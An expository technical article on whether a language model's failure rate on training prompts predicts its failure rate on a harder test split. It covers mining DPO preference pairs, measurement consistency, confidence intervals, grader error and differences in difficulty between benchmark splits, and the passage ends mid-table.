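# Whether a Low Failure Rate on Training Prompts Predicts Failures on a Harder Test Set

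## What failures on training prompts are collected for

A language model's failure rate is the share of its responses that a specified grader marks wrong, under specified sampling settings. Developers often measure this rate on the prompts they used to train the model, then pair each wrong response with a right response to the same prompt and train the model to favour the right one. This practice requires few resources, and many published training recipes include it. However, the model may fail more often or in different ways on other prompts, and a developer who looks only at the training prompts cannot tell.

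### From questions to preference pairs

Benchmarks usually have at least a training split, which developers train models on, and a test split of separate prompts for evaluating the result. Many also have a development set, which developers consult while they work and whose results are often published in place of test results. BIRD, the source of much of the evidence below, has 9,428 training questions and 1,534 development questions, drawn from 95 large databases. Its task is text-to-SQL, in which the model receives a question in English and a description of a database and must write a query in SQL, the standard database language, to fetch the answer.

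One BIRD development question asks how many male customers in North Bohemia have an average salary above 8,000. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, print two answers to it from the same model at different stages of training. The prompt lists the relevant tables and columns with a few sample values, among them "central Bohemia" as the name of a region. Both answers join the customer table to the district table and filter by sex, salary and region. They differ in one letter of the region filter:

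- Wrong: `district.a3 = 'North Bohemia'`
- Right: `district.a3 = 'north Bohemia'`

The database stores the name with a lowercase "n", so the first query matches no rows and returns a count of zero. A careful reader could have inferred the spelling from the sample value in the prompt.

The wrong answer came from the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a question $q$, a database description $d$ and a written-out solution $c$, Liu and colleagues minimise

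$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(c \mid q, d)\right]$$

where $\pi(c \mid q, d)$ is the probability the model gives to the solution and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. The loss falls as the given solutions become more probable. No wrong answer appears anywhere in it, and this has a cost. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, the probability of incorrect solutions to the same problems rose too, and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

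Preference training adds the missing contrast by using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, which is called the negative. If the Bohemia question were in the training split, the query with the lowercase "n" would be the chosen response and the query with the uppercase "N" would be the negative.

### What a negative does to the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from a fixed collection of such pairs. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score responses; DPO does without one. It gives each response $y$ a score computed from the model's own probabilities,

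$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

and the loss for a single pair compares two such scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ($w$ for "win") and $y_l$ the negative ($l$ for "lose"). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. *DiARC* (2026), which applies DPO to abstract reasoning puzzles, still uses such a copy. The logarithm measures how far the probability of a response has moved since training began. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training ties the model to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between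 0 and 1.

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both scores are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. From there it falls only if the chosen response gains ground on the negative. Rafailov and colleagues work out the gradient, and the resulting update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

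The first term in the square bracket raises the probability of the chosen response, and the second lowers the probability of the negative response. The factor in front is large when the model ranks the negative response above the chosen one, and it shrinks as the model ranks the chosen response further ahead, so pairs the model has already learned contribute little.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the downward push a "negative gradient" in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In their experiments, methods that used it generally beat methods that only raise the probability of good responses, especially when the reference model seldom produced the best responses. Pang and colleagues found something similar on the maths problems. One round of training on pairs brought accuracy to 73.1%, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning only on the model's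 own correct solutions.

Pushing negatives down has side effects, though, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small open model, Pythia-410M, on a public set of human preferences. The log-probability of the negatives fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of the chosen responses also fell, by 11.90. The margin grew by 14.45 and the loss improved, even though a typical chosen response became roughly 150,000 times less probable. Pang and colleagues saw the same decline under plain DPO, which reached only 61.8% on the maths problems; their 73.1% came from a loss with an extra term that keeps the chosen response's probability up. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO can also shift the lost probability to responses that mean the opposite of the chosen one, mainly when the chosen and rejected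 responses are similar. A negative is therefore worth its side effects only if it corrects an error the model would otherwise make in cases that matter.

### Why developers mine the training split

Mining means sampling a model on many prompts and keeping the responses that fail. Developers mine training prompts because these already come with answers. Pang and colleagues compared each final answer with the one in the dataset, so they did not have to ask another model to judge the reasoning, which language models did unreliably.

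Test prompts often have reference answers too, but if a developer collects failures from them for training, they no longer work as a test. A better test score may then show only that the model has learned those particular corrections, and no unused prompts remain to check whether it has learned more than that. Smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, can also leak information from the test set. Pang and colleagues decided when to stop training by the score on 1,000 training questions they had held back. Prompts that a developer draws at random from the training split and holds back in this way form a validation slice. Liu and colleagues picked their SFT checkpoint by its score on the development set, which probably inflates their development figures a little.

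Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a full example of mining in *ExCoT*. They collected up to 32 solutions with written reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each training question in BIRD and in Spider, an older and easier text-to-SQL benchmark. They gave GPT-4o the structure of the database but no reference query. They ran each query on a local copy of the database and marked it correct if it returned the same result as the reference query, even if the SQL differed. They used the correct solutions, which covered about 5,600 BIRD and 6,100 Spider questions, for SFT of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for a first round of DPO.

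Those first negatives were off-policy, since a different model had made the mistakes. Zhai and colleagues then ran two on-policy rounds, which used responses generated by the current version of the model being trained. The updated Llama model generated up to 32 new solutions to each training question, and the researchers checked these by executing them and used the new pairs in the next round. Accuracy on the BIRD development set was 58.14% after SFT, 66.30% after the off-policy round and 68.51% after the two on-policy rounds.

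### Two decisions that rest on the training failure rate

The developer has to decide whether there is enough left to correct. A prompt yields a pair only if its samples include at least one right and one wrong response. Suppose every response fails independently with probability $p$. Then $N$ samples contain both kinds with probability

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With 16 samples per prompt, 56% of prompts produce at least one failure at a failure rate of 5%, and 15% do at a failure rate of 1%. Doubling the samples to 32 raises the 15% only to about 27%. Real yields are lower because failures cluster on the hard prompts and the easy ones produce none.

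Developers do run out of failures on their training prompts. In ExCoT, the number of usable pairs fell from over 2,000 at the SFT stage to about 560 by a third on-policy round, and the later rounds brought small gains or even reduced accuracy. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for their last two rounds, making responses more varied, in the hope of getting enough wrong answers. Liu and colleagues got only 100 to 300 pairs from Spider's 7,000 training prompts, compared with 1,500 to 2,500 from BIRD, which was one of their reasons for centring the study on BIRD. Stopping is sensible if the model has few errors left to make on any prompts, but it leaves errors uncorrected if the model still fails on prompts outside the training set.

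A very high failure rate also leaves the procedure with too few pairs. For at least a fifth of BIRD's training prompts, Liu and colleagues got no correct solution in 16 attempts, so they could not form pairs from those prompts. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the dataset's human-written solution to the set of correct solutions.

The developer also has to decide which errors to correct. Unless the developer intervenes, each type of error appears among the mined negatives as often as the model makes it on the mined prompts. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) trains a model to play a pupil with a fixed misconception, and takes its negatives from the SFT model's own failures. When feedback does not address the misconception, most of these negatives show the simulated pupil dropping it anyway and giving the correct answer. That is the model's dominant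 error, so the negatives target the right error, provided it also dominates on new prompts.

*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which concerns a classifier of polarising text, shows how much the aim of collecting failures can matter. DPO made the model miss fewer polarising texts but raise more false alarms. With 330 pairs, misses fell from 158 to 132 and false alarms rose from 137 to 155, for a small overall gain. With 721 pairs, misses fell to 64, but false alarms reached 274 and the overall score dropped below its starting point. The team attributes the drop to noise in the pairs. For a later run, the team built 299 pairs only from inputs that the SFT model had got wrong, 62% of them from false alarms and 38% from misses. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) sets the proportions of its error types by hand because the natural ones were uneven.

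Zhai and colleagues compared negatives that look very unlike the correct query with near misses. With GPT-4o's solutions, the least similar negatives gave 66.30% on the BIRD development set and the most similar gave 61.99%. With the model's own solutions, the most similar negatives scored higher, 67.21% against 66.95%, but that difference is too small to rely on.

### Optimism and difficulty shift

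Both decisions go wrong if the training failure rate is a poor guide to the test failure rate, and there are two separate reasons why it might be. Write $F_{\text{train}}$ for the failure rate on the training prompts, $F_{\text{new}}$ for the rate on new prompts from the same source, and $F_{\text{test}}$ for the rate on the test split. Then

$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{train}} = (F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{train}}) + (F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{new}})$$

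The first bracket is optimism, the amount by which the failure rate on trained prompts falls below the rate on new prompts from the same source. It arises because the model has already trained on these prompts, and a developer can measure it by keeping some prompts out of training. Liu and colleagues trained their models on 16 worked solutions to each BIRD training question for up to four passes, so a model could have trained on a question 64 times before they collected its failures. The second bracket reflects distribution shift, which is any difference between the sources of the training and test prompts. A shift that makes one split harder for the model than the other is a difficulty shift. A model that had never seen the training prompts would show no optimism on them, but it would still fail more often on the harder split.

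Spider gives an idea of the size of the gap. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned solved at least 99% of its 7,000 training prompts at least once in 16 attempts, so they failed every attempt on no more than about 70. They gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on at most 300 or so others. Every sampled answer was right on the remaining prompts, about 95% of the total, so the failure rate on the training split cannot have been much above 5%. On the development set, with the same sampling temperature and the same kind of execution check, 20% to 25% of the SFT models' answers failed. How much of the difference comes from optimism and how much from difficulty cannot be determined from these counts.

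Test prompts can also be easier than training prompts. Zhai and colleagues report that GPT-4 gets 46.35% right on BIRD's development set and 54.89% on its test set. Four other models from outside the project also scored higher on the test set, by between half a point and 2.3 points, while the two ExCoT models scored about the same on both. These scores aren't direct evidence about the training split, but they show that a benchmark's hidden test set isn't always harder than its development set. If the test prompts are easier than the training prompts by more than the optimism, the training failure rate overstates the test failure rate. For example, if the optimism were 5 points and the test prompts were 8 points easier, the training failure rate would be 3 points too high, and the developer would keep collecting negatives for errors that the model seldom makes on the test prompts.

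## Measuring failures the same way on both splits

The gap between the training and test failure rates divides into optimism and difficulty shift only if the developer measured both rates the same way. Otherwise, part of the gap comes from differences in measurement, and it's impossible to tell how much from the two rates alone. The prompt template, sampling temperature, number of samples per prompt, response length limit and grader all need to match.

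It is easy to measure the two failure rates differently because they usually come from runs with different purposes. Developers set up a mining run to produce many varied failures and an evaluation run to produce a score they can publish. Pang and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 1.3 in their last mining rounds.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that changing the temperature alone can change a model's failure rate. In its example, a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 ranges evenly from one third to 1. On average it fails 33% of the time. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it fails only the questions on which its chance was below one half. Those make up 25% of the set, so the failure rate drops by 8 points.

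Prompt templates and length limits also affect the failure rate. According to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), instruction-tuned models lose accuracy when a prompt departs from their training format, and a low length limit cuts off the reasoning before it reaches an answer. Harder prompts tend to need longer answers, so even a shared limit can cut off more responses on the harder split. It helps to count cut-off responses separately from finished wrong answers.

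The response budget can have a large effect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that check AI-written clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. Each checker scored pairs of notes, one with an error and one without, and the study measured how often it scored the flawed note lower. Ties counted half, so chance was 50%. When the error was a missing fact, one checker rose from 54.6% to 66.9% after the researchers let it reason first and raised its limit from 1,024 tokens to 12,000. They kept everything else, including the prompt, the same.

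In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the kind of sampling details a comparison needs. They sampled four responses per training prompt at temperature 0.8, drawing each token from the most likely candidates that together hold 95% of the probability. Changing the grading model or the grading instructions altered which responses they selected for training but had little effect on the trained model's performance.

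### Failing responses and failing prompts

A developer can count the share of responses that fail or the share of prompts with at least one failing response. Suppose 3% of responses fail and the developer draws 16 per prompt. If every prompt carries the same 3% risk, the share of prompts with a failure is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%$$

If 3% of the prompts fail every time and the others never fail, the share of prompts with at least one failure is 3%. Real data fall somewhere between this extreme and failures spread evenly across prompts. In an invented example, 480 of 500 prompts never fail and the other 20 each fail on 12 of their 16 responses. The failure rate across all responses is again 3% (240 of 8,000), but 4% of prompts fail at least once.

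The prompt-level rate rises with the number of samples per prompt. If every response has a 3% chance of failing, the rate is 11% at four samples and 39% at 16, so a developer who sampled the training prompts 16 times and the test prompts four times would find a large difference between two identical splits. The response-level rate has the same expected value at any number of samples, so it is better for comparing splits. The prompt-level rate is more useful for planning because it measures how many prompts can supply a negative.

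Some papers report a third quantity, the share of prompts on which every attempt fails. For most of Liu and colleagues' models, this share was 1% or less on Spider's training prompts. Comparing it with the share of failing responses on the development set would overstate the gap between the two splits.

### Error bars for a handful of failures

Low failure rates rest on few failures. Suppose a model answers 500 unrelated prompts once each and fails 15 of them, a rate of 3%. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ responses. It runs from 1.5% to 4.5%. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, is

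$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$, and runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. The true rate could therefore be well under 2% or close to 5%.

The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative, both of which take a few lines of code with SciPy, a standard Python library.

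When the model makes no errors, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures on 300 independent prompts ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). Zero failures in 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, and the Wilson interval extends to 1.3%. Rates for a single difficulty tier are based on even fewer failures, and reweighting the tiers to match the test split carries that uncertainty into the combined estimate.

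### Why 8,000 responses can be worth fewer than 700

These intervals assume independent responses, and repeated responses to one prompt are not independent. If a prompt has already failed three times, a fourth failure is unsurprising and adds little information about other prompts. Miller separates the two sources of noise. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

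$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own probability of failure and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single response to that prompt. Extra samples shrink only the second term. If the 500 prompts happen to include too many hard ones, sampling each of them another hundred times won't help.

The remedy is to compute the error by prompt. Let $r_i$ be the share of prompt $i$'s responses that fail and $\bar r$ the average of these shares, which is the failure rate. Then

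$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

In the invented case of 20 failing prompts, this gives a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. Treating all 8,000 responses as independent would give 0.19 points, less than a third as much. About 670 independent responses would give the same standard error as these 8,000. With 670 as the sample size, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 2.0% to 4.6%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates standard errors that account for repeated samples, using the per-question results that common evaluation software already saves.

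A developer who only wants to measure a failure rate should therefore spread the budget over as many prompts as possible. With 8,000 unrelated prompts and one response to each, the figure of 0.19 points would be correct. A developer who is mining for pairs still needs several samples per prompt.

The appropriate error bar also depends on the population of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed questions, the only source of error is randomness in the responses, which is about 0.1 points in the invented case. This error applies when predicting how many failures another run on the same 500 prompts would produce. Comparing the training source with the test source requires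 the larger error, 0.66 points, because another draw of 500 prompts might have contained 10 hard ones or 30.

### When the grader is wrong

Let $f$ be the true failure rate, $a$ the share of correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and $b$ the share of wrong responses that it marks correct. The developer observes

$$\text{observed rate} = f(1-b) + (1-f)a$$

The first term consists of real failures that the grader caught, and the second of correct responses that it rejected. With invented error rates of $a = 2\%$ and $b = 10\%$, the results at two true failure rates are:

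| True failure rate | Real failures caught | Correct responses rejected | Observed rate | Correct responses among the mined "failures" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 18% | 16.2% | 1.6% | 17.8% | 9% |

At the lower failure rate, grader error makes the model appear to fail almost three times as often as it does. More than two thirds of the negatives are actually correct answers, and DPO would make the model less likely to produce them. The same grader does little harm at a failure rate of 18%. Grader error is therefore most serious where the model seldom fails, which is often where developers get their negatives when they mine prompts the model was trained on.

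Grading errors distort the comparison between splits less. The difference between the observed rates is the true difference multiplied by $1-a-b$, so here a 17-point difference shrinks to 15. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor for the loss of training signal when an unreliable grader supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning. However, the formula holds only if $a$ and $b$ are the same on both splits. If correct answers to the harder prompts take more varied forms, a rule-based grader may reject more of them, and the developer would mistake a grading problem for a difficulty shift.

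In principle one can solve for the true rate:

$$f = \frac{\text{observed rate} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

At low rates, this requires an implausibly exact value of $a$. If the observed rate is 2.9%, the estimated true rate is 1% when $a$ is 2% and 2.1% when $a$ is 1%. Suppose the grader rejects four of 200 responses known to be correct. The estimate of $a$ is 2%, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the model may not have failed at all.

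Reading a random sample of the rejected responses is more informative. If 31 of 100 are actually wrong, then about 31% of the observed 2.9% failure rate is real, or 0.9% of all responses. Any wrong responses that the grader accepted would add to that figure. The 31 wrong responses can also be used as negatives.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rule-based checkers in mathematics reject many valid answers because they recognise too few equivalent forms, while language-model judges accept wrong solutions. In one of the paper's set-ups, a fast rule-based checker grades every answer and a small language model rechecks the rejected ones. For mining failures, this can be a good trade-off even if the second grader is lenient. At a true failure rate of 1%, cutting $a$ from 2% to 0.5% while doubling $b$ to 20% would lower the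 share of correct answers among the mined failures from 69% to 38%.

### Prompts that share a source

Prompts can also depend on one another. The roughly 11,000 training and development questions in BIRD come from only 80 databases, and a model that misinterprets one column may fail every question that involves it. The same problem arises when several prompts draw on the same document or conversation.

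Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school maths problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small maths model on them. With 100 templates and one variant of each, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score in only 51% of draws. If a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between sources, taking $m$ prompts from each multiplies the variance of the score by about

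$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

$\rho$ was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic but typically only 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Sharing a source therefore does not always have such a large effect.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for shared sources. For large $n$ it amounts to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(r_i - \bar r)\Big)^2}$$

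where $c$ runs over the databases or documents. Deviations that point the same way within a source add up before squaring and so enlarge the error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one. The method needs a reasonable number of sources, though. When there are only a few, Qiu recommends estimating $\rho$ from earlier evaluations and widening the interval accordingly.

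When the test split contains new databases, a developer should hold back whole databases for validation. If the developer instead holds back random BIRD questions, the model will have trained on other questions about the same databases, and its failure rate on the validation slice may be lower than on unfamiliar databases.

Qiu's first analysis contained a leak of this kind. GSM-Symbolic has templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 original problems. Within each level, Qiu first divided the templates into a pilot part for estimating $\rho$ and a held-out part for checking the predictions. Most of the original problems behind the pilot templates also appeared in the held-out part. When Qiu divided the templates by original problem instead, the results for single attempts barely changed. For success within 16 attempts, the adjusted intervals on ten templates contained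 the true score 76% of the time, down from 80%, although part of that drop may reflect the smaller number of distinct problems available for estimating $\rho$.

Fox and colleagues tested whether an automatic optimiser could improve the checkers by rewriting their prompts. They split their clinical data by consultation because notes from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts. The optimiser learned from 45 consultations and kept or rejected rewrites based on their results on another 20, the acceptance split. The researchers tested each winning prompt once, at the end, on the remaining 47 held-out consultations.

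| Checker | Gain on 20 acceptance consultations (95% interval) | Gain on 47 held-out consultations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the note fact by fact | +5.2 points (−4.2 to +16.2) | −2.3 points (−7.4 to +2.7) |
| Scores the whole note at once | +7.3 points (−7.0 to +25.0) | +0.4 points (−12.6 to +13.3) |

Even on the acceptance split, the interval for each gain included zero. The optimiser had also picked each winner from nine candidates using those same 20 consultations, and the best of nine noisy scores is likely to be too high. In an earlier search, the winning prompt had raised false alarms on 2 of 22 error-free notes, or 9%. On new data the rate was 22%, which is within the Wilson interval for 2 in 22 (about 2.5% to 28%).

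A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate on a validation slice runs the same risk. The slice was a fair measure before the choice, but the chosen checkpoint's failure rate on it will tend to be lower than its true rate. To estimate the true rate, the developer needs a second slice that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

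## Benchmarks whose training and test questions differ in difficulty

After a developer has measured both splits the same way, optimism and distribution shift could still explain a gap between them. The developer can learn something about the shift before sampling any responses, because the paper introducing a benchmark normally describes how its creators assigned questions to the splits. If they assigned the questions at random, the splits differ in difficulty only by chance. Any other procedure can make one split harder, which some creators intended.

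### Questions that an older model got wrong

HotpotQA consists of 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer one of them, a model must name the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" was due out. One paragraph identifies him as the singer, Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun.

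Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) sorted the *HOTPOTQA* questions before splitting them, because they wanted to test models on questions that need both paragraphs and that the best models of the time could not answer. They first read roughly three to ten questions by each of their most productive workers, who together had written over 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they labelled all of that worker's questions "easy".

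Yang and colleagues sorted the remaining 94,690 questions by three-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into three parts, trained a question-answering model on two and ran it on the third, and repeated this until every question had been answered by a model that had not trained on it. They labelled a question "medium" if the model answered it correctly and with confidence, and "hard" otherwise. They then distributed the hard questions at random over the training split, a development set and two test sets.

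| Label | Training split | Development set | Each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18,089 (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 56,814 (63%) | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 15,661 (17%) | 7,405 | 7,405 |

Under this procedure, the model failed on none of the medium questions in cross-validation, because any question it failed was labeled hard. A model of the same design later answered 44% of the development questions exactly right, a failure rate of 56%. If it failed equally often on unseen hard questions from the training split and never on unseen medium ones, its failure rate across both groups would be about 12%. The 44-point gap between the two failure rates would be due entirely to the difference in difficulty, since the calculation includes no questions the model trained on.

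The real gap was probably somewhat smaller, because a single answer is a noisy test of whether a model can solve a question. The model must have answered some medium questions correctly by luck, and a retrained model would miss those.

The gap may be very different for a modern model, because the labels record which questions were difficult for one 2018 model. If a newer model's mistakes were unrelated to the older model's, it would fail equally often on medium and hard questions, and any gap between the splits would come only from the easy questions. Models tend to share some difficulties, so a gap probably remains, but measuring it requires running the newer model.

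How well the labels reflect difficulty also depends on the task. In one version of the benchmark, the model receives ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, while in the other it has to find the relevant paragraphs among more than five million. Yang and colleagues found that this search was as difficult for medium questions as for hard ones, so the labels are little help in predicting the failures of a system that fails mainly because it retrieves the wrong text.

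The medium questions differ in content too. About 32% of them ask for something that meets several conditions at once, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", compared with 15% of questions in the development set. If a model still fails on such questions, a developer who uses it to mine the whole training split may therefore collect too many negatives of this type.

The hard questions were divided at random, so the 15,661 in the training split come from the same source as the development and test questions. A developer can hold some of them back as a validation set that is as hard as the test set. The easier questions are still worth training on. When Yang and colleagues removed the easy and medium questions from training, exact answers on the development set fell from 43% to 31%, though the model also had far fewer questions to learn from.

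### Problems with human difficulty ratings

APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems from websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, divided evenly into a training and a test split. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, give the number of problems in each difficulty tier overall and in the test split. Subtracting one from the other gives the training counts:

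| Tier | All problems | Test split | Training split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 1,000 (20%) | 2,639 (53%) |
| Interview | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Competition | 1,361 | 1,000 (20%) | 361 (7%) |

More than half of the training problems are introductory, compared with a fifth of the test problems, and the share of competition problems is nearly three times as high in the test set. How much this difference raises the test failure rate depends on how often the model fails in each difficulty tier.

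The tiers come from the websites' own ratings. On Kattis, for example, a problem rated below 3 counts as introductory, one between 3 and 5 as interview level, and one above 5 as competition level. The sorting didn't use a model, so these labels should stay accurate longer than HotpotQA's, but they still need to be checked against the model being studied. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-Neo, fully solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.6% of the interview problems and none of the competition problems. But three of their four models passed a larger average share of test cases on interview problems than on introductory ones. Those models could barely program, so this isn't strong evidence about current ones.

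Grading is also less strict on the APPS training split than on the test split. A program has to pass all of a problem's test cases to count as correct. The test problems average 21.2 test cases each, which accounts for about 106,000 of the 131,777 in APPS and leaves roughly 26,000 for the training problems, or about five each. A wrong program is more likely to pass five test cases than 21, so a model could show a lower failure rate on the training split even if the problems were equally difficult. Wrong programs that pass the training test cases could also be used as the chosen responses in preference pairs.

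Hendrycks and colleagues checked how often wrong programs pass when a problem has very few test cases. GPT-Neo passed 12 of the 890 test problems that have only two test cases, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They note that these 8 amount to less than 1% of the problems the model failed to solve. The 8 are also two thirds of the programs that passed. The problems with two test cases came mainly from Kattis, and the team put them in the test split because competition problems were scarce, so the mix of websites probably differs between the splits as well.

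The training split isn't always the easier one. MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rates its problems at five levels of difficulty. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, count the problems at each level, numbering the levels from 0 to 4:

| Level | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 564 (7.5%) | 437 (8.7%) |
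| 1 | 1,348 (18.0%) | 894 (17.9%) |
| 2 | 1,592 (21.2%) | 1,131 (22.6%) |
| 3 | 1,690 (22.5%) | 1,214 (24.3%) |
| 4 (hardest) | 2,304 (30.7%) | 1,324 (26.5%) |

The average difficulty level in MATH is 2.51 in the training split and 2.42 in the test split, so by this measure the training problems are slightly harder. The difference is too large to be chance, but its effect is small. Even if a model failed 40 percentage points more often at the hardest level than on the other problems, the extra hard problems would raise its training failure rate by less than two points. If a model fails much less often on the training problems than on the test problems, the difference in levels cannot be the reason.

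Some developers also divide MATH differently. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set to get more training data. They chose the remaining 500 at random and checked that their difficulty levels were representative of the original test set. If the 4,500 have the same mix of levels, the hardest level makes up about 29% of the enlarged training set, which brings the two sets closer in difficulty. A model trained on this version has also seen most of the original test problems.

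### New test sets that turned out harder

Two sets of questions can differ in difficulty even if their creators try to make them equal. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, they drew new images from the same larger collection as the original and matched its mix of search terms. A random selection of aeroplanes would not have matched, because the most common search term for aeroplanes in the original was "stealth bomber". For ImageNet, they collected new photographs from Flickr and had crowd workers check them, as the original team had.

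Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. There were 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, so sampling error could account for only one or two points.

One suspect was the reuse of the original test sets. Researchers had compared models on them for about a decade and kept the designs that scored well, much as a developer might keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. If this had inflated the scores, the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite when they fitted a line through the accuracies of all their models:

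$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They acknowledged that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

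They also describe a simple model of how a difference in difficulty could produce such a regular pattern. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

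Making the test set harder on average, without changing the spread of difficulty, lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ by the same amount for every classifier. Item response theory builds on the same idea.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. For the seven models in the paper's main results, converting the published accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$ gives drops between 0.42 and 0.47. A single drop of 0.45 comes close to reproducing the new failure rates of very different models:

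| Model | Failure rate, original test | Failure rate, new test | Predicted by a drop of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
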